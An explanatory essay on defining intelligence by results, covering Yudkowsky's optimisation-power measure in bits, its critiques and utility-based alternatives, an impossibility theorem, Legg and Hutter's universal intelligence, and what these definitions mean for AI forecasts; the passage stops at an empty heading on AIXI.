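# Defining intelligence by optimisation power or economic output, and what the definitions do to AI forecasts

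## What does it mean to define intelligence by its results?

Neither psychology nor computer science has an agreed definition of intelligence. Most dictionaries define it as a group of mental abilities, such as reasoning, learning and understanding. Another tradition, common among artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, defines it by results. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it achieves what it aims at, whatever goes on inside it. An agent here is anything that acts towards an end, such as a person, an animal, a machine or perhaps a company.

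The review *Defining Intelligence* warns that inconsistent definitions can fragment research and hinder communication. They also make AI forecasts harder to compare, because two people who each give a year for "human-level AI" may have different events in mind and may use different measurements to judge how near those events are.

### Abilities and results

Intelligence tests sample a person's abilities. The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern test in 1905 from 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and remembering digits, and he scored each child against others of the same age. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), traces the later history. David Wechsler added non-verbal problems because he thought Binet's tests put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage. John Raven used only sequences of shapes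 for the subject to continue. A modern intelligence quotient (IQ) shows where a person stands in a population whose average is set at 100. The scores are stable over time and predict academic performance well, though psychologists still dispute whether the tests capture all of intelligence.

Reaching the moon took abilities of this kind, but it also took money, rockets and a large workforce. Project Apollo, which landed twelve astronauts there, cost the United States $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Of the $25.8 billion, $9.4 billion went on launch vehicles. The staff of the space agency NASA grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966. Over roughly the same years, the contractors' workforce on the programme rose from 36,500 to 376,700, and NASA also drew on universities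 and research institutions, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

When intelligence is defined by results, whether it has increased depends on where the boundary around the agent is drawn. The United States could not land a person on the moon in 1960 but could in 1969, though its engineers can hardly have become much cleverer in between. Someone who defines intelligence by abilities will attribute the change to money, machinery and organisation, while someone who defines it by results will count the change as a real gain in the power to reach a chosen end, provided the agent is the whole programme and not a single engineer.

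The writer Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, disputes the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. A competent head on a body without arms or legs would not escape a lion. Humans also have an upright walk, vocal cords, skilled hands and a brain that can absorb culture, and over many generations culture produced the tools that keep lions at a distance. Vinding would drop the word "intelligence" here and say instead that the ability to achieve goals comes from a large set of tools, including the brain, which is necessary but, for nearly all human purposes, not sufficient.

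Vinding was responding to a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, which includes the opposing argument that the point of cognitive ability is to make the most of whatever tools are available, so tools increase the cleverer agent's lead. The example given is the mathematician John von Neumann, who achieved far more than someone with an average brain could have. Vinding agrees that von Neumann was a mathematical genius but doubts that this would have helped him much in taking over the world, because there are many separate kinds of ability.

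Apollo shows that one intelligent person is not enough for a large achievement. But most of what NASA added after 1960 was other people, who also contributed their own thinking, so Apollo leaves open how much of such an achievement comes from thought and how much from everything else. Vinding later built two rival models of AI's future on that question.

### Legg's catalogue

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky counted 18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, and dismissed the first two groups as black boxes "containing human parts". For example, one dictionary defines intelligence as the capacity to learn, reason and understand. Someone who wants to build an intelligent machine then has to define those three words, each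 of which already assumes something like a human mind.

He found more to use among the AI researchers' definitions. Legg and Hutter's own is that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum called it "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in a space of possibilities that looks immense beforehand. None of the three definitions mentions memory, language or understanding.

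Yudkowsky's sorting is a little too neat. The "dictionary" group also includes encyclopedias, a text from the American Psychological Association and a statement with 52 expert signatories. Some psychologists define intelligence by results. Robert Sternberg calls it "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain", within one's own social and cultural setting, and Howard Gardner includes the ability to create products that a culture values. Some AI researchers do not mention goals, including Roger Schank, who says only that intelligence "means getting better over time".

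The AI researcher John McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Under this definition, the work of Apollo's planners counts as intelligence but the rocket fuel does not, which is close to how most people use the word. But an observer who sees only results cannot tell which part of them came from computation. Finding out requires looking inside the system, or varying its other resources while its thinking stays the same.

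Legg and Hutter found three features that recur across the list of definitions: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They do not claim that any one definition is correct. Their own definition leaves out learning and understanding because an agent would need both to succeed in many environments. *Universal Intelligence* turns their definition into a formula that adds up an agent's success over all computable environments.

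### Yudkowsky's criteria for a good definition

Yudkowsky's own definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means reaching outcomes that rank high in the agent's preferences, in many different fields, without lavish resources. He hoped to quantify one part of this, optimisation power, in bits. Optimisation power is how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been without the agent. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky should think instead in terms of a production function, which gives the expected output from a given mix of inputs. In reply, Yudkowsky set out what he wanted from any definition of intelligence, drawing his first comparisons from flight.

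A definition of intelligence should separate function from form. The Turing test doesn't, because a machine passes it if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. It resembles the rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone design an aeroplane. A definition should also give a quantity. "Gets off the ground" is enough to sort flying things from the rest, but an engineer needs a figure for lift to calculate how much an aircraft requires and how far the present design falls short. The quantity should not take humans as its standard. Yudkowsky illustrated this problem by imagining the Wright brothers using a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon, with marks for wingspan and manoeuvrability.

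Legg and Hutter reject IQ as a measure for machines on related grounds. An IQ score ranks a person against a population. One machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology, so a rank among them would mean little and would soon be out of date. Some test items are also unsuitable, since remembering digits and doing sums, which once seemed hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer.

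Agents with different goals are harder to compare because of how decision theorists describe goals. Suppose a town beside a river would most like a road bridge, then a footbridge, and least of all no bridge. This is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes without showing how much better one is than another. A utility function adds that information by giving each outcome a number, such as 10 for the road bridge, 6 for the footbridge and 0 for no bridge. If one builder offers a guaranteed footbridge and another offers an even chance of a road bridge or no bridge, the town takes the footbridge, because it is worth 6 and the gamble averages 5.

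If every number is multiplied by 5 and then increased by 3, the outcomes score 53, 33 and 3 and the gamble averages 28, so the town still takes the footbridge. Its choices in every other gamble would stay the same too. U and aU + b describe the same preferences for any positive a and any b, so preferences determine a utility function except for its scale and starting point.

This rules out an otherwise attractive definition of an agent's intelligence as the average utility of the outcomes it achieves. The town that got its footbridge could have scored 6, 33 or any other number. A neighbouring town that wanted a library has its own equally arbitrary scale, and there is no fixed way to convert between the two. Average utility therefore cannot rank agents that want different things, though it can compare one agent's results on different occasions if its utility function stays the same.

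Often an observer does not know what an agent wants. Yudkowsky asked for a definition that lets people recognise intelligence by watching, without assuming a goal in advance. But any outcome looks like a success if someone decides afterwards that it was the goal. Someone could claim, for example, that a lottery was aiming for the exact six numbers it drew. Yudkowsky's remedy is to give such complex goals a very low prior probability and simpler goals a higher one. Judging every agent by the same goal does not work. Legg and Hutter remark that if success meant survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

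A definition should also give credit for creative shortcuts. Skill at chess is a poor measure of general intelligence because the rules forbid actions that are possible in real life, such as taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand or shooting the opponent. Finally, a definition should match common sense. It should give a very high score to something that can build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures its energy, but not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

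Yudkowsky would also have liked an operational test, a procedure that anyone could follow to obtain the number. He admitted that this conflicts strongly with two of his other wishes, to compare agents with different goals and to give credit for shortcuts. Chess ratings, for example, work because all the players pursue the same goal under the same rules, so they can't cover agents with other goals or give credit to an agent that would win by unplugging its opponent.

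He gave up the test when faced with the conflict. In his view, nobody can measure optimisation power exactly on a real-world problem, just as nobody can calculate exact probabilities for one, though rough methods may still be useful. This is a major problem for forecasters, who need numbers that somebody can collect.

### What a forecaster predicts

Those numbers depend on the definition. A forecaster who thinks of intelligence as a set of abilities will predict the year in which AI outscores people on tests, and will treat rising test scores as progress. A second, who thinks of it as the power to get results, will look for finished work, such as a working program or a new drug. For a third, who adds up results in money, the obvious total is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. An AI system could pass every examination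 without changing GDP, in which case the first forecaster would conclude that the predicted event had happened and the third would not.

Vinding considers global GDP a far better measure than IQ of how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide variety of goals. A person of average IQ can now cross an ocean in a day, which no genius could do in 1700. He also uses GDP to question fears of a sudden leap in AI capability. GDP is a single, informative number with countless causes, and people do not seem to fear that a country's GDP will explode once it reaches a certain level. The analogy works only if AI capability also has many causes of comparable weight, which his opponents deny.

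This leap is called a takeoff or an intelligence explosion, though the terms differ slightly. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or effect, and people disagree about whether it would last days or decades. An intelligence explosion is one way a takeoff could happen, in which AI improves AI, the improved AI is better at making further improvements, and capability grows faster and faster. Muehlhauser and Helm trace the idea to I. J. Good's writings between 1959 and 1970. Some economists use the term only for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

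In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", and argues that the growth assumptions behind it lack support. An IQ score gives a position in a population, so "a thousand times more intelligent" has no meaning on that scale. Anyone who asserts or denies the hypothesis therefore needs to define intelligence by a quantity that can grow a thousandfold. Candidates include optimisation power, research output and GDP, which need not grow together.

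Evidence alone does not settle the disagreement, because people interpret it through the conception of intelligence they already hold. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish "realists", who regard intelligence as one universal capacity, from "pluralists", who see many capacities that no common scale can measure. Realists interpret scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as they grow larger, as movement towards general intelligence, while pluralists see only better performance on particular benchmarks. When a model fails, realists suspect an engineering problem and pluralists a fundamental mismatch. Oldenburg et al. infer these positions from researchers' methods and interpretations, not from a survey, and acknowledge that many people fall in between.

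They place Legg and Hutter's definition on the realist side, because it combines weighted performance across all environments into one score. Intelligence can be defined by results without combining them in this way. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also equates general intelligence with success at many kinds of goals in many environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, but denies that it is a unified capacity. It predicts that AI will be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and will sometimes make errors that few people would make. If that is right, there may be no single date on which AI reaches "human level", and forecasters have to specify which goals they mean, and in which environments.

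## How can optimisation power be measured in bits?

*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a procedure for calculating optimisation power from a set of possible outcomes, the agent's preference ordering and the outcome the agent achieved.

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
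4. Take the base-2 logarithm of this fraction and change its sign.

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and an agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good as the one it got, a fraction of 1/4, so it scores −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. If only one random try in a million would match a solution, that solution scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 20.

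He restated the idea six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he explained why the measure uses a logarithm. The improbabilities soon become too large to write out. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also allow scores from independent tasks to be added. An agent that hits a one-in-four target in one task and a one-in-eight target in another has hit a one-in-32 target overall, so its scores of 2 bits and 3 bits add up to 5 bits.

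Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends on the resources used as well as on this number. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" differently, to mean the skilled effort that goes into improving a system.

### From counting to probabilities

Counting works only if the outcomes are finite in number and equally likely to come about by chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The optimisation power of an outcome x is then

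OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the default probability. A score of 2 bits now means that the default chance of doing this well was one in four.

Suppose a town prefers a road bridge to a footbridge, and a footbridge to no bridge. Without a builder, it has a 1/8 chance of getting a road bridge, a 1/8 chance of a footbridge and a 3/4 chance of nothing. A footbridge scores 2 bits, because the default chance of a footbridge or better is 1/4. A road bridge scores 3 bits and no bridge scores 0.

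Actions often have uncertain results, so the power of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a builder's action guarantees a footbridge, its power is 2 bits. If it gives an even chance of a road bridge (3 bits) or nothing (0 bits), its power is 1.5 bits.

The same rule gives 0.625 bits to a builder who does nothing, since the town sometimes gets a bridge by luck and that bridge counts towards the builder's score. A vandal who prevents any bridge from being built scores 0. No outcome can score below 0, so the measure can't register harm.

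Yudkowsky also described his measure as a kind of entropy, which measures disorder in physics and uncertainty in information theory. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote several critiques of the measure, showed that the comparison fails when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance of getting the best or the fourth best of eight outcomes, which score 3 bits and 1 bit. The rule for entropy would average the two scores and add one bit for the uncertainty, giving 3 bits, the same as a guarantee of the best outcome. Uncertainty about the result can't add that much optimisation power, so the measure has to leave out the extra bit.

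Repetition causes a different problem. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits each time, but solving the puzzle twice doesn't make it any stronger. The reader proposed distinguishing the total bits a system has exerted from the bits it can be expected to exert on each occasion. Only the second quantity describes the system's ability, and an observer has to estimate it from a limited number of trials, some of which may have been lucky.

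### Bits as evidence of an agent

The number of bits can also be read as a measure of how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that nothing was steering events. Yudkowsky therefore treats a high score as strong evidence that something was steering them.

The evidence is worthless if someone makes up the goal afterwards, as in the lottery example. Yudkowsky's test is whether stating the goal and the agent's power shortens the whole description of what happens. Claiming that a mind wanted one exact sequence of 30 coin tosses doesn't shorten the description, because writing down that goal takes as many bits as writing down the tosses. For a strong chess player, the short statement "this player wants to win and is very good" predicts the results of many games.

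Another reader compared the reasoning to a familiar mistake in statistics. Suppose any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits, and the observed result scores 10. That score is evidence against an optimiser, which would have done much better, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The score has to be compared with what we would expect from an optimiser as well as from chance.

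### Small targets that are easy to hit

A reader called Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks, each of which calls for a string of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must sound like a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less. If there were a million times as many pleasant songs as constant strings, the song would score about 20 bits less. Yet composing the song is harder, since a few lines of code can produce a constant string.

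Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because a person sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the mental work of finding it. A mind that tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed would have more trouble finding the constant string. He concluded that "impressiveness" is a complicated notion that depends on how human minds search and has to be built from the more primitive notion of optimisation.

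He is right about blind search, which would need about 2^9,999,999 tries on average, a number some three million digits long. But few real searches are blind. In the discussion under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where Toby repeated his question, another reader supposed that the tester gave a graded answer instead of a pass or fail. If it reported how many pairs of neighbouring bits differ, a searcher could go along the string, flip everything from each bit onwards, and keep each change that lowered the number. About ten million tries would be enough. The score would still be 9,999,999 bits, because the formula doesn't account for feedback.

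Toby added that a string encoding the answer to a large travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through many cities, could also have only two acceptable versions. It would then score as much as a constant string of the same length. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) made the same point by comparing subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Nobody knows a fast general method for satisfiability. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator doing the subtraction then scores as many bits as a machine that could solve some of the hardest problems in computing.

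Legg had raised this objection in the discussion of Yudkowsky's first post. A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. Armstrong gave the example of an agent whose goal is to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. The agent scores about 33 bits if the printer handles ten digits and about 66 if the printer handles twenty, although the answer is the same and just as obvious.

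Yudkowsky answered Legg by distinguishing how hard a problem feels, how much optimisation power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. The chess champion Garry Kasparov had to work for every game he won, whereas the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, worked once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Yudkowsky argued that the fair comparison is between Kasparov and Deep Blue, which exerted optimisation power in every game even though its programmers no longer had to.

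Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had offered the number as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and a simple program on modest hardware should not get a huge score on such a measure. His objection seems correct, because the bits measure how far an outcome departs from what chance would have produced, which is a poor guide to the quality of the thinking behind it. An AI system's score could double because it was given a bigger printer, so a forecaster could not tell from the score alone whether the system had improved.

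### What the goal and the situation contribute

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compared two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by the agent's preferences and one that delivers a taco. The reader pointed out that pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. The measure counts only the final state, so the agent gets credit for whatever the button's maker had already done.

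Knowledge can have the same effect as machinery. One comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a village idiot who happens to learn the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now reach outcomes that Einstein cannot, so he has more optimisation power, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky would accept that the man has more optimisation power. He told another critic that a person who loses the use of their limbs becomes less powerful, and that if they still get their way, they must be very intelligent.

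An AI's goal can also limit its score. The same comment gives the example of an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next toss. The default chance of success is about one half, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere to power an endless search of the universe for proof that the coin is gone. Yudkowsky, however, wanted any builder of a Dyson sphere to score very high. An observer could measure the hidden ability by scoring the AI on building the sphere, but the AI pursues that goal only as a means.

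Critics noted that an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, gets the maximum score if it can run indefinitely. The reply, in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, was that the measure applies to a whole system in its actual circumstances. If somebody will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and its search would take a century, it scores nothing. Similarly, an AI that could easily reach its goal in an empty world might score close to zero when competent opponents are trying to stop it. A score in bits therefore applies to an agent together with its hardware, deadline and rivals, rather than to an algorithm alone.

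### Who chooses the default distribution?

Every score depends on what the person measuring assumes could have happened instead. Yudkowsky's first example was a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10^29 atoms. A working car is extremely improbable among all the ways of arranging those atoms, but much less so among all the running vehicles that could be made from them. An observer who considers only rearrangements of the air conditioner's parts will get a third figure for the same car.

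People usually measure from a baseline closer to ordinary human competence than to random chance. Yudkowsky observed that a solution people find without effort seems probable to them, so they give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. If a solution has a one-in-a-million chance of arising from random noise but one person in four would think of it, it scores about 20 bits against the random baseline and 2 bits against the human one. He thought people said AI had made no progress partly because they measured machines from a human baseline, which the machines of 2008 had not reached.

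The default distribution also depends on the environment. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* remarked that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a sensible default distribution has to reflect that. But working out how likely a taco is in each place means working out how hard it is to get one, which the measure was supposed to quantify. The reader thought that finding the default distribution was basically the entire problem.

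The observer's own beliefs are a poor baseline because they already take the agent into account. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is almost certain that they will arrive, so measured against his beliefs the friend's driving scores close to 0 bits. To get a sensible score, he has to ignore the driver but keep the streets, and imagine a car that turns at random at each junction. An observer can do that only after deciding where the driver is, so the measure is better at confirming a suspected agent than at finding an unknown one.

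Some readers concluded from this that optimisation power depends too much on the observer. To someone who could predict everything, no outcome would be improbable, so nothing would count as an optimiser. The defence is that the calculation uses how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, not what the observer actually expects, and even an observer who knows better can work that out. This works as long as the supposition is clear, but Armstrong doubted that it always is. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the agent exists, so a world with the agent and a world without it are never exactly the same outcome, and someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

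The problem is worse for comparisons over time. If free translation software becomes common, a letter is more likely to be translated by default, so a system that translates letters scores fewer bits even though its ability hasn't changed. Comparing AI systems across years would require one fixed default, and the scores would then depend heavily on which year's default was used.

### Attempts to use utilities

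Yudkowsky's formula uses only the ranking of solutions, so it ignores the size of any improvement. *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong's first post on the subject, objects that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, in which case nobody would need to fear the AI. A commenter attributed this to the problem being solved rather than the formula. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This reply fairly defends the number as a measure of rarity, but a forecaster who wants to know how large an AI's effects will be also needs the size of the improvement.

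Because the measure ignores the size of utilities, it can also rank actions wrongly. The town's utilities are 10 for a road bridge, 6 for a footbridge and 0 for nothing, so a guaranteed footbridge is better than an even chance of a road bridge or nothing, which averages 5. The footbridge also scores higher in bits, at 2 against 1.5. If the road bridge were worth 100, the gamble would average 50 and the town should take it, but the footbridge would still score 2 bits and the gamble 1.5.

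The obvious remedy is to put utilities into the formula, but the result should then be the same for U and aU + b, which describe the same preferences. The AI researcher Alex Altair ran into this difficulty when he tried to define optimisation power by how fast expected utility rises. The town's default expected utility is 2, and a footbridge raises it by 4, but if every utility is multiplied by 5, the gain becomes 20. Altair tentatively divided the rate of increase by the size of the expected utility, which gives the footbridge a score of 2 on both scales. But adding 3 to every utility raises the default to 5 and changes the score to 4/5.

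*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst outcome. Yudkowsky's formula takes −log₂ of the default probability of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The new formula takes −log₂ of the share of default expected utility that those outcomes contribute. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every utility, doesn't change the score. In the town, the road bridge contributes 1.25 of the default expected utility of 2, a share of 62.5 per cent, and scores 0.68 bits. The footbridge scores 0 because outcomes at least that good contribute the full 2.

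The formula's weakness is that its result depends on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome cannot happen. If a catastrophic flood with a utility of −990 and no chance of happening is added to the list, the road bridge's score changes to 2.99 bits and the footbridge's to 1.99, though nothing in the town has changed. The flood is so bad that the differences between the other outcomes hardly count, and the scores return almost to the 3 and 2 that the ranking gave. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says this distortion can make the score arbitrarily low, but that does not happen in this example.

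John Wentworth instead used the length of descriptions. An efficient code gives probable outcomes shorter descriptions than improbable ones. Wentworth showed how to turn any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into a probability distribution, by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising expected description length. In the town's code, a road bridge takes 0.1 bits to describe, a footbridge 4.1 and no bridge 10.1.

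*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the bits in this measure are just relabelled units of utility, so their scale is equally arbitrary. The footbridge saves 6 bits over no bridge only because its utility is 6 units higher. If all the utilities were multiplied by 5, it would save 30 bits.

Yudkowsky had suggested a variant that avoids the scaling problem. It ranks all possible plans by expected utility, rather than ranking outcomes, and measures what fraction of them are at least as good as the agent's. Rescaling the utilities leaves the order of the plans unchanged. But the observer must now weight the plans as well as assign the right probabilities to their results. If the agent understands the world better than the observer does, the observer will underrate its plans. The main sign of this would be that the agent's plans keep turning out better than the observer expected.

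### The impossibility result

A theorem from 2023 limits what any formula can do, including one designed to avoid these failures. Let p be the default distribution, q the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and u the agent's utility function. We might reasonably want a measure of optimisation power to meet six conditions.

1. Continuity: small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
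2. Multiplying u by a positive number does not change the score.
3. Adding a constant to u does not change the score.
4. The score is zero whenever q and p have the same expected utility.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. If an agent chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the chance of each.

The theorem covers finite sets of outcomes and agents that are not indifferent between all of them. A measure meets all six conditions if and only if it is the expected utility of the action on some suitable scale. The scale must represent the agent's preferences, vary continuously with them and with p, and give the default distribution an expected utility of zero.

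A measure can meet all six conditions. One that does so divides the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which gives the footbridge (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. But the six conditions conflict with a seventh, informal wish that the measure be interesting and not behave strangely. Claude Shannon's theory of information was useful because it revealed things that are hard to see from probabilities alone, and a theory of optimisation should do the same for utilities. This measure does not, because it only restates expected utility in new units. It also behaves strangely, since adding the impossible flood cuts the footbridge's score from 0.4 to 0.004. The theorem leaves open whether some cleverer scale would be interesting, so it is evidence against a satisfactory measure of this kind, not proof that none exists.

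Yudkowsky's original measure fails three of the conditions. It gives 0.625 bits for doing nothing, which breaks the fourth, and it favours the footbridge even when the road bridge is worth 100, which breaks the fifth. Its scores can also change abruptly. If the town gradually comes to like having no bridge as much as a footbridge, the footbridge's score stays at 2 bits until the two are tied, then drops to 0.

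The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the sixth condition. He defines disturbance as how far an action moves the world from its default, for good or ill. The amount of optimisation is the least disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high as the action's, so disturbance that doesn't raise expected utility adds nothing to the score. In symbols, the score is the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least that of q. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another, equal to the sum of p(x) log₂(p(x)/p′(x)) over all outcomes x. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to get from q to a distribution as good as the default.

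The guaranteed footbridge has an expected utility of 6. The smallest disturbance that achieves the same expected utility is 0.57 bits, which leaves the chance of a footbridge at 12.5 per cent and raises the chance of a road bridge to 52.5 per cent. The table applies three of the measures to the town's original utilities.

| What the builder does | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's bits | Gain divided by range | Garrabrant's bits |
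|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees a road bridge | 10 | 3 | 0.8 | infinite |
| Guarantees a footbridge | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Even chance of a road bridge or nothing | 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 2 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevents any bridge | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.32 |

Garrabrant's measure meets the first five conditions and gives sensible scores to the vandal and the idle builder. But it gives an infinite score to anyone who makes the best outcome certain, even if that outcome already had a one-in-eight chance. The score is infinite because of the order of the two distributions in the divergence. With p′ first and p second, the guaranteed road bridge would score 3 bits, as it does on Yudkowsky's measure.

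The fifth condition is also open to question. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a dull job or get away with an armed robbery that pays less. The robbery is harder to carry out, but the condition requires it to score lower. That is right if optimisation power should measure how much the agent wants an outcome, but the bits were originally meant to measure how difficult the outcome is to achieve.

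Altair came to think that optimisation should be defined by preference orderings after all. On this view, an optimising process is one that moves the world up an ordering, which doesn't require utilities. In natural selection, for example, mutations arise and some of the mutants die, without anything weighing up gambles. Only an agent that must choose between gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 60 per cent chance of a better one, has to decide how much better the second outcome is. If this is right, the objection that Yudkowsky's measure ignores utilities would be much weaker.

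Rankings have their own drawback when success is spread over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers an agent that passes through a series of ranked states. Ranks can't be added or averaged, so the only way to summarise the series is to pick one of them, such as the median, and that choice is arbitrary. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on from the bottom would allow addition, but it assumes a utility function that nobody has justified, in which every step up the ranking is equally valuable.

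## Can success be added up across all environments?

Optimisation power measures how well an agent did at one task in one set of circumstances. Comparing agents in general requires combining their results from many tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, combines an agent's results from every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones.

### How the formula works

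In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. The agent's only aim is to collect reward. The environment sets the rules for earning it, so one environment can reward winning at chess and another escaping a maze. Trainers use food in the same way to set goals for animals that can't follow spoken instructions. Every agent faces the same goals, which avoids the problem of comparing agents that want different things.

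One of their examples is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The game lasts ten rounds and gives a reward of 0.1 for each correct guess. A player who always guesses one head will be right half the time and can expect a total reward of 0.5. A player who always guesses two heads can expect 0.25. This expected total is the agent's value, V, in that environment. No environment may give a total reward of more than 1, because otherwise a good agent and a mediocre one could both collect infinite reward in an endless game.

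There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests do something similar. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

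The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Printing a typical random string of the same length takes a program about as long as the string. The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition needs a fixed "reference machine", a theoretical computer that can run any program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language.

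An environment's weight is 2^(−K), which halves with each extra bit. This is also the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ that keeps to the limit on reward. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

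| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's value | Agent B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Maze | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Auction | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.475 |

Agent A wins narrowly, although it is useless in the maze and at the auction. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, questioned this kind of weighting. Occam's razor favours short programs as solutions, but here the programs are the problems, and longer ones are harder and should arguably count for more. He also saw that this is difficult to arrange, because infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero as complexity rises. A finite number of environments therefore always determines nearly all of an agent's score.

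Legg and Hutter argued that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, which plays chess very well but can do nothing else. A basic learner that records which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. It scores higher still if it remembers two turns instead of one, or plans two turns ahead. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

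### AIXI

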